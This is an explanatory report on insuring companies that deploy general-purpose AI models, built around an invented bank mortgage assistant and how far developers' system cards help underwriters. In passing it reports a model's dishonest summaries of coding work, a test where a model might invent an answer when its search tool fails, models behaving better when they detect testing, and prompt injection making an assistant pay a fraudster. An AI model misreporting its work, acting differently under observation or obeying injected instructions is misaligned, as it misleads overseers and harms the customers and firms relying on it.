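# Insuring companies that deploy general-purpose AI models: how far underwriters can rely on developers' safety evaluations

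## Who insures companies that deploy AI models, and what do the policies cover?

General-purpose AI models are trained on very large amounts of text and other data and can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing code, reading documents and operating other software. A few companies train and release these models, and many more build products on them. Some of those products will give customers bad advice, leak their data or send money to the wrong place. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold a form of insurance against such losses since 2018, but most other insurance products of this kind date from 2024 or later. Since 2025, many insurers have also prepared wording that would exclude AI losses from the policies companies already hold.

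A claim usually involves three parties. The developer trains and releases the model. The deployer uses the model in its own product or operations and buys the insurance. The customer deals with the deployer and suffers the loss when the product fails. Sometimes a vendor builds the product and sells it to the deployer.

The following example and its figures are invented. A bank uses a general-purpose model to build an assistant that answers mortgage questions and refunds fees in one million conversations a year. The bank fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset of transcripts from old customer calls. It connects the assistant to product documents, where the assistant looks up rates and charges before answering. It also adds a refund tool, software that lets the assistant send money to an account without an employee's approval. Each of these changes is an adaptation, meaning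 that it makes the deployed system differ from the model the developer tested.

The bank might want to insure against both third-party liability and first-party losses. If the assistant wrongly assures a customer that she can repay her mortgage early without a charge, and she does so, her claim against the bank is a third-party liability. If the assistant refunds a fee to the wrong customer and the bank cannot get the money back, that is a first-party loss because the money was the bank's own.

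### The terms of a policy

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. An underwriter assessing the bank's assistant would want to know what it can do without human approval, how often it errs and how much an error costs. The price the bank pays is the premium. Premiums from all the insurer's customers together have to cover expected claims and the insurer's expenses, plus a margin in case claims are higher than expected.

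The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose one outdated page in the bank's document store leads the assistant to misstate the same repayment charge in 50,000 conversations, and each customer loses $500. The losses total $25 million, enough to exhaust a $25 million limit even before legal costs. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the cover. Insurers often add exclusions by endorsement, a page that amends the standard policy, though an endorsement can also widen cover.

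Cover for AI losses is affirmative when the policy names them as insured, and silent when the policy doesn't mention AI but might cover the loss anyway because it doesn't exclude it. With silent cover, the insurer has charged nothing for the risk, and the policyholder learns whether it is covered only when it makes a claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) classes most of insurers' current AI exposure as silent. The report is about how insurers could come to cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance for AI agents. Others work for insurers (QBE, Generali), brokers (Aon, Tysers) and AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI). The case for more AI insurance therefore comes partly from people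 who stand to gain from it, although only Trout takes responsibility for every statement in the report.

According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), insurers discovered some twenty years ago that their ordinary property and liability policies were paying for hacking losses that nobody had priced. They excluded those losses, and a separate cyber insurance market developed to cover them. Lyons sees the same sequence starting again with AI, but faster.

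### What the bank's existing policies might pay

Commercial general liability insurance is the standard policy for harm a business does to others. In the usual US form, Coverage A covers bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B covers "personal and advertising injury". Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* explains that this second category traditionally includes defamation, invasion of privacy and the misappropriation of advertising ideas. The mortgage customer lost money but suffered none of these harms, so general liability insurance probably would not pay for her loss even if no AI were involved.

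Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, is more likely to pay. It covers financial harm that clients suffer through mistakes in a professional service, and a wrong statement about a loan looks like such a mistake whether a person or a model made it. But the bank cannot be sure of payment. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, a study of how insurance products treat AI threats, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge that unless a professional policy expressly addresses the use of AI, payment for a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact) depends on the policy's wording.

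Technology E&O insurance protects firms that supply technology to others. The bank supplies loans rather than technology, so this policy matters mainly if a vendor built the assistant. The bank could then claim against the vendor, whose insurer might pay. According to Leung and colleagues, technology E&O often excludes or under-insures AI that a company has built in-house.

Cyber insurance fits both failures badly because neither involved a break-in. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, coded 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control, such as patching or login checks, would have applied to 329 of them (reported in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). This is one analyst's coding, and it covers controls rather than policy wordings, but it suggests that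 most AI incidents so far have not resembled intrusions.

The wrong refund is the harder case because professional liability insurance pays claims that other people bring, and here the bank itself has lost the money. If the assistant simply picked the wrong account, the bank may have to absorb the loss. If a fraudster used prompt injection, typing instructions that manipulated the assistant into paying, the cyber policy may apply, depending on whether the manipulation counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. Crime insurance, which covers theft and fraud, might also apply, but its wording is disputed too. Leung and colleagues class questions like these as silent exposure, where the insurer has neither accepted nor refused the loss.

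### The exclusions available since January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording on which most US general liability insurers build. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a law firm's briefing, puts ISO forms beneath about 82% of US property and casualty policies. In January 2026 three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the US association of independent insurance agents, sets out their scope:

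- CG 40 47, the broadest, removes bodily injury, property damage and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes personal and advertising injury only.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy part, the one for products and completed operations (harm from goods already sold or work already finished).

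All three share a definition of generative AI. CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines it as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video and code. The bank's assistant clearly meets this definition, and the adaptations don't change that. The model's origin doesn't matter either, since Lathrop GPM reads the exclusions as applying equally to tools a company builds and tools it buys.

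The words "arising out of" help make the exclusion broad. A contractor who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim on that job, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Courts have not yet tested the wording. For the bank, though, the ISO forms remove less cover than their breadth suggests. They exclude injury, damage and Coverage B claims, and the mortgage customer's loss was none of these. The forms would matter if the assistant showed one customer's account details to another and the first customer sued for invasion of privacy.

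An exclusion written by the insurer W. R. Berkley threatens the bank more directly. It is an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', fiduciary and E&O policies, and the mortgage claim would most likely fall under E&O. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies to any use, deployment or development of AI, including content that AI generates. A bank with this exclusion in its E&O policy would have little basis for arguing that the claim is covered.

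Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched US state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, in 49 states and the District of Columbia. There had been none in mid-2025. Of the 4,078 records, 2,369 were in force. Rosanes reports both figures and adds that 3,955 of the records concern lines of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry, including E&O.

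These figures count regulatory filings. A US insurer generally files a form with a state's regulator before using it there, and a record in force allows the insurer to attach the exclusion in that state but does not add it to any policy. Because the records are state-level, one insurer's form can appear many times. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) refers to policies in its headline, but the article counts the same 2,369 filing records and no policies. It also names large insurers that had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April, including Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W. R. Berkley.

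Insurers file forms they may not use because they want the option ready and because, in many states, filing early starts the approval period. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains that underwriters then apply the forms case by case. It also cites an analysis of filings from January to April 2026, in which seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which begin to pay when the limit of the policy beneath them runs out. So a bank could lose AI cover in its upper layers of insurance even if its first layer still includes it.

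In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer interviewed for the same Insurance Journal article expected rapid adoption, but pointed out that a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell now that nearly every business uses AI. Kenneally argues that many companies have already lost protection without knowing it. But she also cautions that filing an exclusion does not mean an insurer has implemented it, so the filing counts don't show how many companies this affects. Brokers have begun to push back. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

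### Policies that name AI

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo, three of the best-known names in affirmative AI cover, are managing general agents. They assess customers and issue policies on behalf of insurers, who carry the risk and pay the claims. Chaucer and Axis Capital, for example, carry the risk on Armilla's policies. Armilla and Testudo both work through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors back specialist insurance.

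Armilla's policy comes closest to addressing the bank's mortgage problem. It expressly covers third-party financial loss from hallucination, inaccuracy and drift (the gradual worsening of a model's results as real-world conditions diverge from its training data), as well as wrong decisions and improper tool use by AI agents. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January and lists financial services among its priority sectors (Armilla AI, 2026). AIUC has a higher limit, $50 million according to Leung and colleagues, and ties the cover to an audit against its own standard.

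Testudo began underwriting in January 2026. Its planned policy covered third-party financial loss from errors in AI output, along with intellectual property claims, defamation, injury, property damage and unintended disclosure of data. It was meant for companies that use a vendor's generative AI in their operations, including customer-service chatbots. But before the launch, Big "I" reported that Testudo would not insure developers and vendors that customise or modify a foundation model (another name for a general-purpose model) to create a specific application. The bank is not a vendor, but it has fine-tuned a model and built an application on it, so it would need to ask whether Testudo would count it as one of those developers.

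Under Munich Re's aiSure, a company that sells AI gives its customers a performance guarantee, which Munich Re backs. The insurer Mosaic now sells cover built on aiSure to AI developers and vendors, with initial capacity of up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. A bank that runs a model for its own customers is not the natural buyer, but it could benefit if its vendor offered such a guarantee. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a liability policy for small businesses in March 2026.

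More companies began selling AI cover in the autumn. Beazley added endorsements covering the voluntary shutdown of AI systems and regulatory penalties (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). The start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million*). The cyber insurer Cowbell announced a separate AI liability policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, available from 1 January 2027.

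Cowbell's policy comes closest to describing the wrong refund. It is triggered by an "AI Incident", which includes inaccurate output, action without required approval and manipulation by outsiders. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists "Direct Transaction Loss" among the insured losses, meaning unrecovered funds lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures. In one of Cowbell's own scenarios, reported in Bacudo (2026), *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, an AI agent misreads approval statuses and releases duplicate payments, some of them unrecoverable because the supplier has gone into liquidation. The bank's case is less clear-cut because its assistant had authority to make refunds and chose the wrong account without being manipulated or skipping an approval. The bank would have to show a control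 failure, and it might be too large to buy the policy.

Cowbell will sell on a non-admitted basis. A non-admitted insurer operates outside a state's ordinary licensing of insurers and policy forms, so it can write unusual cover, but its customers may have less protection if it becomes insolvent. As of August, Rosanes had found no admitted product that replaced the cover that the exclusions remove.

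Coalition, another cyber insurer, rejects separate AI policies. Its December 2026 endorsements affirm that existing technology, media and professional liability insurance covers AI. Michael Phillips, who heads its cyber underwriting, argues in Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) that those policies should cover AI explicitly instead of leaving it unmentioned or to a separate product. Armilla argues that wording adapted from older policies does not match the ways AI fails. Each company recommends the design it sells. A separate policy gives the buyer a separate coverage limit, but two insurers can disagree about which policy covers a loss near the boundary between them.

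| Product | Intended buyer | Main insured losses | Stated limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic with Munich Re aiSure | AI developers and vendors | Defined failures of AI performance | 15 million (EUR, USD or CAD) | Coverager |
| Armilla | AI firms, mid-sized and large companies | Model errors, harmful output, agent failures, data leakage, property damage, regulatory violations | $25 million | Armilla AI |
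| AIUC | Companies with AI agents | Hallucination, intellectual property infringement, data leakage | $50 million | Leung and colleagues |
| Testudo | Companies using vendors' generative AI | Financial loss from output errors, intellectual property, defamation, injury, property damage, data disclosure | None stated | Big "I" |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | Small and medium-sized US businesses with AI agents | Incident costs, lost transactions, runaway usage charges, liability claims | None stated | Insurance Journal |
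| Coalition endorsements | Holders of its technology, media or professional cover | AI errors in services, AI-made content, regulatory violations, hijacked AI accounts | None stated | Insurance Journal |

Insurers differ in how they test a system before offering these terms. Some policies exclude faults that originate in the developer's model. Kenneally calls the specialist policies narrow and their limits low for the risk. Trout and colleagues think a single company could get total cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers first cooperate on data and standards.

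### What insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues provide the most systematic view of this market, comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions as they stood in May 2026. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairings, with language models helping to find sources. They coded a pairing as affirmative if the public material named the threat or used wording broad enough to cover it, silent if coverage was open to argument, and excluded if the wording ruled out coverage.

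The coders classed 243 pairings as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. For the other 969, the product was irrelevant to the threat or the public evidence was too thin. Affirmative pairings make up 52.7% of those where insurers have taken any visible position. The coders read product pages, press releases, filings and trade reports, not the contracts that customers sign, so a web page promising cover for hallucination was enough for an affirmative code. According to the study, the affirmative total is therefore an upper bound, and a count based on actual policy wordings would probably be substantially lower.

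With that reservation, eight products claim to cover hallucination, so insurance is on offer for the bank's mortgage failure. Cover for the refund tool is less clear. Security researchers warn that an AI agent's design leaves it open to manipulation if it has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted sources and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The bank's assistant arguably has all three, since it handles account data, reads whatever customers type and sends out messages and money. No product in the study expressly covers or excludes that combination. Leung and colleagues argue that a company with such a system should change its design before looking for insurance, and that an underwriter should treat the design as a reason to accept or refuse the risk.

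The number of products covering a threat also does not track how often that threat has caused recorded harm. A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven affirmative products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Slow decay in a model's accuracy seldom makes the news, so the lack of recorded incidents may reflect poor reporting as much as low risk. Insurers' claims records would be better evidence, but none of the affirmative products has a published loss history. Armilla and AIUC had sold this cover for less than two policy years when the study appeared, and Munich Re does not publish losses for aiSure. An underwriter quoting for the bank's assistant therefore has few past claims to work from, and has to look for evidence in the system itself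 and in the results of tests on it.

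## What do developers' safety evaluations measure, and what does an underwriter need to know?

An underwriter will probably find the developer's own test results first. A developer releasing a major model usually publishes a system card, a document describing its tests and their results. Developers use these tests mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough to release and which safeguards it needs. The bank's insurer has the narrower task of estimating how much money the assistant is likely to lose in a year.

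Knowing what the model can do isn't enough to answer that. Capability is what a model achieves when a tester sets it up to do well. Behaviour is what it tends to do in a given situation, such as whether it reports that it could not find an answer. Loss frequency is how often a deployed system costs somebody money. The bank's model may be able to read a mortgage contract perfectly and still answer without opening it once in a thousand conversations. Even then there may be no loss, because the customer may ignore the answer or check with a branch before she repays.

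### What is in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers refusal of harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, health advice, hallucination, behaviour as an agent and dangerous capabilities. The section on hallucination, which is the closest to the bank's mortgage failure, is less than a page long. The section on alignment (whether the model does what its developer and users intend) is about 24 pages, and the one on monitorability (whether people can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's reasoning) is more than 25. Page counts are a crude measure, but this division of space fits a document about whether to release a model.

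Anthropic's cards cover similar topics. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the November card section by section, from biological and cyber threats to safeguards and the safety of agents.

The underwriter has to check that a card describes the model the bank uses. OpenAI followed the Astra card with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) in October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, so a one-year policy could easily outlast several versions. The November card covers two models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work, so a bank answering a million routine questions would more likely choose Sol.

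Most of the figures that follow come from Anthropic, which releases its most capable model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved.

**Dangerous capabilities.** These tests measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers. The result is often the share of set tasks the model completes, and developers may test without the usual safeguards to see the full extent of the danger. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, according to a table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61%, but the two scores can't be used to rank the models because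 each company used its own tasks. OpenAI also converts its results into ratings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models rate Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities.

Hardly any of this is relevant to the bank's likely claims. The model does not need knowledge of pathogens to answer a customer's question about a repayment charge, and a lower biological risk rating would not make a wrong refund less likely.

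**Refusal of harmful requests.** OpenAI gives its models difficult prompts and measures the share of answers that contain nothing its policies forbid. Developers less often publish rates from actual use, but Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June that the model's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. That rate does not measure how often the safeguards miss something harmful or block a harmless request.

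Few mortgage customers will ask for anything dangerous, so this type of test matters little to the bank either. The bank needs the assistant to refuse other requests, such as to recommend one loan over another when the bank has no permission to give advice, and a developer has no reason to test for that. The results for Fable also don't describe every answer a deployer's customers receive, because a less capable Claude model may answer when Fable's safeguards flag a query.

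**Resistance to manipulation.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to drop its safeguards. The Astra card reports tests of jailbreaks, including some spread over several messages, and of prompt injection, the attack that could make the bank's assistant pay a fraudster. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a digital agency's reading of the card for Anthropic's June model, gives a prompt-injection rate of 0.41%.

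This result does bear on the refund tool, but the underwriter has to find out what it measures and which safeguards were on during the test. If it is the share of single attempts that succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 170 attempts. If it is the share of attackers who succeed after many attempts, the bank is much safer. Either way, the developer cannot know how many fraudsters will try the bank's assistant.

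**Honesty and factual error.** Digital Applied's figure is 4.6%, for dishonest summaries of coding work. That rate would trouble a software company, but it shows little about answers to mortgage questions. OpenAI's hallucination test is more relevant because it measures performance in cases that users flagged. These cases are unusually difficult, so the error rate should be higher than in ordinary use. They also leave out errors that nobody noticed, such as a wrong answer about early repayment that a customer believed, and those are the errors that later lead to claims.

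Another test in the Astra card, listed under deceptive interactions with users, involves a broken search tool. The bank's assistant could face the same situation if its document store went offline. It might admit that it couldn't look up the charge, or it might make one up.

**Behaviour as an agent.** Some agent tests measure whether the model finishes a job. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% with safeguards on. Scores in Anthropic's table come from each model's highest available effort setting unless marked otherwise, and a bank may well choose a lower one to save money. The score also doesn't show how the other tasks ended. The bank loses a few minutes of an employee's time if the assistant stops and asks for help, but it loses the money if the assistant refunds the wrong account.

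Other tests measure what an agent does while it carries out a task. The Astra card reports whether the model respects restrictions and warnings. It also includes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on OpenAI's internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This forecast is the nearest thing in the card to a loss frequency, but it is based on coding work by OpenAI's staff. In a change to the card dated 9 September, OpenAI warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

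### What the underwriter needs to know

The underwriter of the bank's policy needs to estimate how often this assistant fails in this use, how much a failure costs, how much the bank uses the assistant, and whether failures occur together. System cards help with the first estimate but contain almost nothing about the other three.

Even for the first, the choice of test questions can greatly change the answer. In the system card for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, OpenAI said it had built its main safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". This makes sense for a developer, which learns more from hard cases, but it makes the results difficult to use in insurance.

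Suppose the assistant errs on 5% of difficult mortgage questions and 0.1% of ordinary ones. If 2% of the bank's questions are difficult, it can expect about 2,000 errors in a million questions. If 10% are difficult, it can expect about 5,900. A test made up only of difficult questions would give an error rate of 5% in both cases, and an underwriter who applied that rate to all the bank's questions would expect 50,000 errors. So the underwriter also needs the error rate on ordinary questions, which the developer could estimate, and the mix of questions the bank receives, which only the bank has.

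The cost of a failure also depends on the bank. The bank might let the assistant refund up to $30 without approval, or up to $3,000. A wrong refund to an existing customer may be easy to reverse, while one to a fraudster probably isn't. Developers rightly concentrate on rare harms that could be catastrophic, but the bank's claims are more likely to come from common errors that cost a few hundred dollars each.

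Whether failures occur together can matter more than how many there are. If the assistant averages 1,000 unrelated errors a year, the total will seldom differ from that by more than about 60, and the insurer can plan for it. If all the errors have a single cause, such as the outdated page in the earlier example, there may be none for years and then 50,000 in a week. The yearly average could be the same, but only the second pattern can exhaust a $25 million limit.

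An insurer with many customers faces the same problem on a larger scale. Insurers call this accumulation, which means that one cause produces losses across many policies. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of foundation models, so one defect could produce claims from many companies at once. They also argue that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, by which they mean consistency, robustness and predictability. If so, losses could grow as capability scores rise, because companies will trust more capable agents with bigger jobs.

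| What the underwriter needs | Closest result from a developer | What the bank would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| How often the assistant misstates a charge | Hallucination in cases flagged by users (OpenAI) | Error rate on its own mortgage questions, with its own documents |
| How often it refunds the wrong account | Prompt-injection rate (Digital Applied); completion of business workflows (Anthropic) | Error rate for its refund tool, in ordinary use and under attack |
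| What a failure costs | None | Refund limits, size of repayment charges, share of wrong refunds recovered |
| How much the bank uses it | None | Conversations and refunds per year |
| Whether failures occur together | None | Documents and instructions that many conversations share |

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, reached a similar judgement about AI in general. According to Live in the Future, the experts found that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice.

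### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks

The most detailed criticism from within the insurance industry comes from Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Its June 2026 white paper, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, argues that current methods of evaluating AI models don't suit underwriting. The paper mainly criticizes benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, said benchmarks indicate what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers care about how and how often models fail, and whether the failures could be correlated (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

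Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists the five gaps that Gallagher Re identifies:

1. Benchmarks measure performance rather than behaviour. A model with a high score can still hallucinate, decide inconsistently or misread instructions.
2. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. This is benchmark contamination.
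3. Narrow evaluation makes models more alike, which increases the risk for an insurer whose customers depend on a few of them.
4. Current methods do not measure whether failures could strike many insured companies at the same time.
5. The range of inputs a deployed system may receive is effectively infinite, and fixed safeguards cannot cover it.

The first gap is real for benchmarks but smaller for system cards. The Astra card devotes many pages to behaviour, including deception and disregard of warnings, but it doesn't give the underwriter a usable rate for behaviour in the bank's use. The third gap is the most speculative. Developers aiming for the same scores could well end up with similar models, but insurers would face concentrated risk anyway because so many deployments rely on three providers.

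Gallagher Re's fourth point is its strongest. A developer tests its own models and has little reason to ask how many companies the same fault would harm at once. Rosanes compares this danger to a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider, which caused an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion in losses, according to industry assessments. The outage shows how much a shared failure can cost, but nothing in Rosanes's account suggests that an AI model failed.

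The fifth gap is less serious than it sounds. Human employees also face an endless variety of requests, and insurers cover their mistakes. If the bank's customers keep asking similar questions, a large random sample of past conversations can estimate the error rate well. But sampling works badly against fraudsters, because they look for inputs that nobody has tested.

The white paper also discusses access to models. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to vetted partners, and Gallagher Re called this a fourth category alongside open-source, open-weight (with trained parameters anyone can download) and proprietary models. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock argued. Insurers would then charge extra for their uncertainty. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and published its findings, but *Gallagher Re calls for improved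 AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the broker thinks insurers need wider independent access than those tests provided.

This part of the argument matters less to the bank, which would use a generally available model. It is also weaker now that Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, because outsiders can use Fable to test most of the underlying model's behaviour, except in the areas that the safeguards block. The bank's cyber insurer has a different worry, which is that attackers with capable models threaten the bank whichever model it uses itself. Gallagher Re cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

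### Have newer models overtaken the scores?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them. As examples, Gallagher Re cites Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score of about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the gap between 95% and 97% is about four questions, which could easily be luck.

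Developers have since replaced both models, but the evidence of saturation has grown. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described GPQA as clearly saturated in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 includes neither GPQA nor HumanEval. Scores on some harder tests are also at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Safety tests can also saturate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes one safety test as saturated and its result as inconclusive.

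A model that gets 98% of a saturated test right still fails 2% of the time. At that rate, it would fail in 20,000 of the bank's conversations a year. Developers move on to harder tests because the old ones no longer show progress, but the insurer would often learn more from a much larger test at the old level of difficulty, since most of what customers ask is easy.

Gallagher Re finds some newer evaluations more useful. Epoch AI combines its own benchmarks with outside ones, which makes contamination less likely. The Omniscience Index, from the company Artificial Analysis, scores hallucination and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) as well as correct answers. A model that declines questions it can't answer correctly would suit the bank better than one that guesses, even if both gave the same number of correct answers.

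The broker also notes that running Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. That is small next to a $25 million limit, so an insurer could afford to test every model its customers use. But these tests cover only the model, so an insurer that wanted the error rate of the bank's assistant would have to test the assistant itself.

### The case for using benchmarks anyway

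Benchmarks can help an underwriter identify applicants that run weak or outdated models and need closer examination, even though benchmark scores can't be used to price an individual risk. Insurers already use other information this way. A car's crash-test rating, for example, helps them compare cars but doesn't predict whether the owner will have an accident.

They do still separate models if the test is hard enough. On AutomationBench, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%. Fable 5.1 came out only ten weeks before its successor, so a deployer that hasn't upgraded may be running a noticeably weaker agent. In a discussion of whether benchmarks are doomed, Epoch AI points out that GPQA dates from the end of 2023 and outlasted a major change in how models work. Benchmark results are also fairly easy to reproduce. When Epoch AI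 compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs, the gaps for seven models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were all under three points and within the range of chance. (Whether insurers can trust developers' safety tests is a harder matter.)

This seems right, but it is of limited use in a market with so few providers. If most applicants use models from the same three companies, hundreds of them will have the same model score. The bank differs from another lender with the same model in its documents, the limits on its refund tool and the checks its employees make. An underwriter can therefore use a benchmark to identify a poor choice of model, but not to tell which of two banks using the same model is safer.

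Using no safety evaluations at all would be worse, though. Global Reinsurance quotes Pocock's warning that without better evaluation, insurers risk "defaulting to scale and brand as proxies for safety". That would steer even more companies towards the same few models.

### What developers could publish at little cost

Global Reinsurance reports that Gallagher Re wants evaluations to measure hallucination rates, the consistency of decisions, how models fail and whether failures could be correlated. Some of this would require new research, but developers could make the results of tests they have already run more useful to insurers by publishing more about those tests.

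The easiest improvement would be to report error rates by task, each with its sample size. If a model makes no errors in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), or 30,000 of the bank's conversations a year. With no errors in 10,000 trials, the upper limit is 0.03%, or 300 conversations. Without the sample sizes, both results would appear as 0%. The tasks should also be common to many deployers, such as answering from a supplied document, admitting that a document doesn't contain the answer, or choosing the right account from a list.

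Developers also need to report the exact model version, safeguards, effort level and instructions behind each result. Anthropic already marks some of its scores "without safeguards". Developers could add how often the model gave different answers to the same question, since they often run a test more than once. Publishing an error rate for a random sample of ordinary use alongside the rate for hard cases would take more work, because someone has to check the answers. Even a few thousand checked conversations would help an underwriter see how much the rate for hard cases overstates the rate in ordinary use.

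Developers could help insurers study correlated failure by releasing the results for each question instead of only the total score. An insurer with customers on two models that each score 95% has spread its risk if the models miss different questions, but not if they miss the same ones. Developers would have to withhold some questions, especially successful attacks and anything that future models might train on, but they could number the questions and publish only whether the model passed each one.

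Developers may hesitate to publish error rates because customers may prefer a rival that publishes none, and a claimant's lawyer could quote the rates in court. Insurers could encourage publication by offering better terms to companies whose model comes with usable figures. Gallagher Re similarly argues that underwriting requirements and prices can influence how openly developers evaluate their models.

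## How far can an insurer trust tests that the developer ran or arranged?

Every figure in a system card comes from a test that the developer ran or arranged with an outside evaluator. An accurate figure can still mislead the bank's underwriter. The developer may have picked the test that made the model look best, and outsiders may be unable to repeat it. An outside evaluator may need the developer's goodwill to do the work. The model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

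### Choosing what to test and report

Suppose a model misstates a charge in 2% of its answers. Its developer tries ten slightly different sets of instructions, asks 200 questions with each, and publishes only the best result. Even if the instructions make no difference, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the ten runs will have at most one error. The developer would then truthfully report an error rate of 0.5% or less in its system card. An underwriter who applied that rate to the bank's million conversations would expect at most 5,000 errors instead of 20,000.

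Cases like this are hard to document because outsiders seldom see the results that a developer left out. The nearest one involves a survey about use of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic cited the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report as evidence that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument and found the evidence inadequate. METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as negative.

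METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, but anyone who read only the original would have mistaken a missing answer for reassurance.

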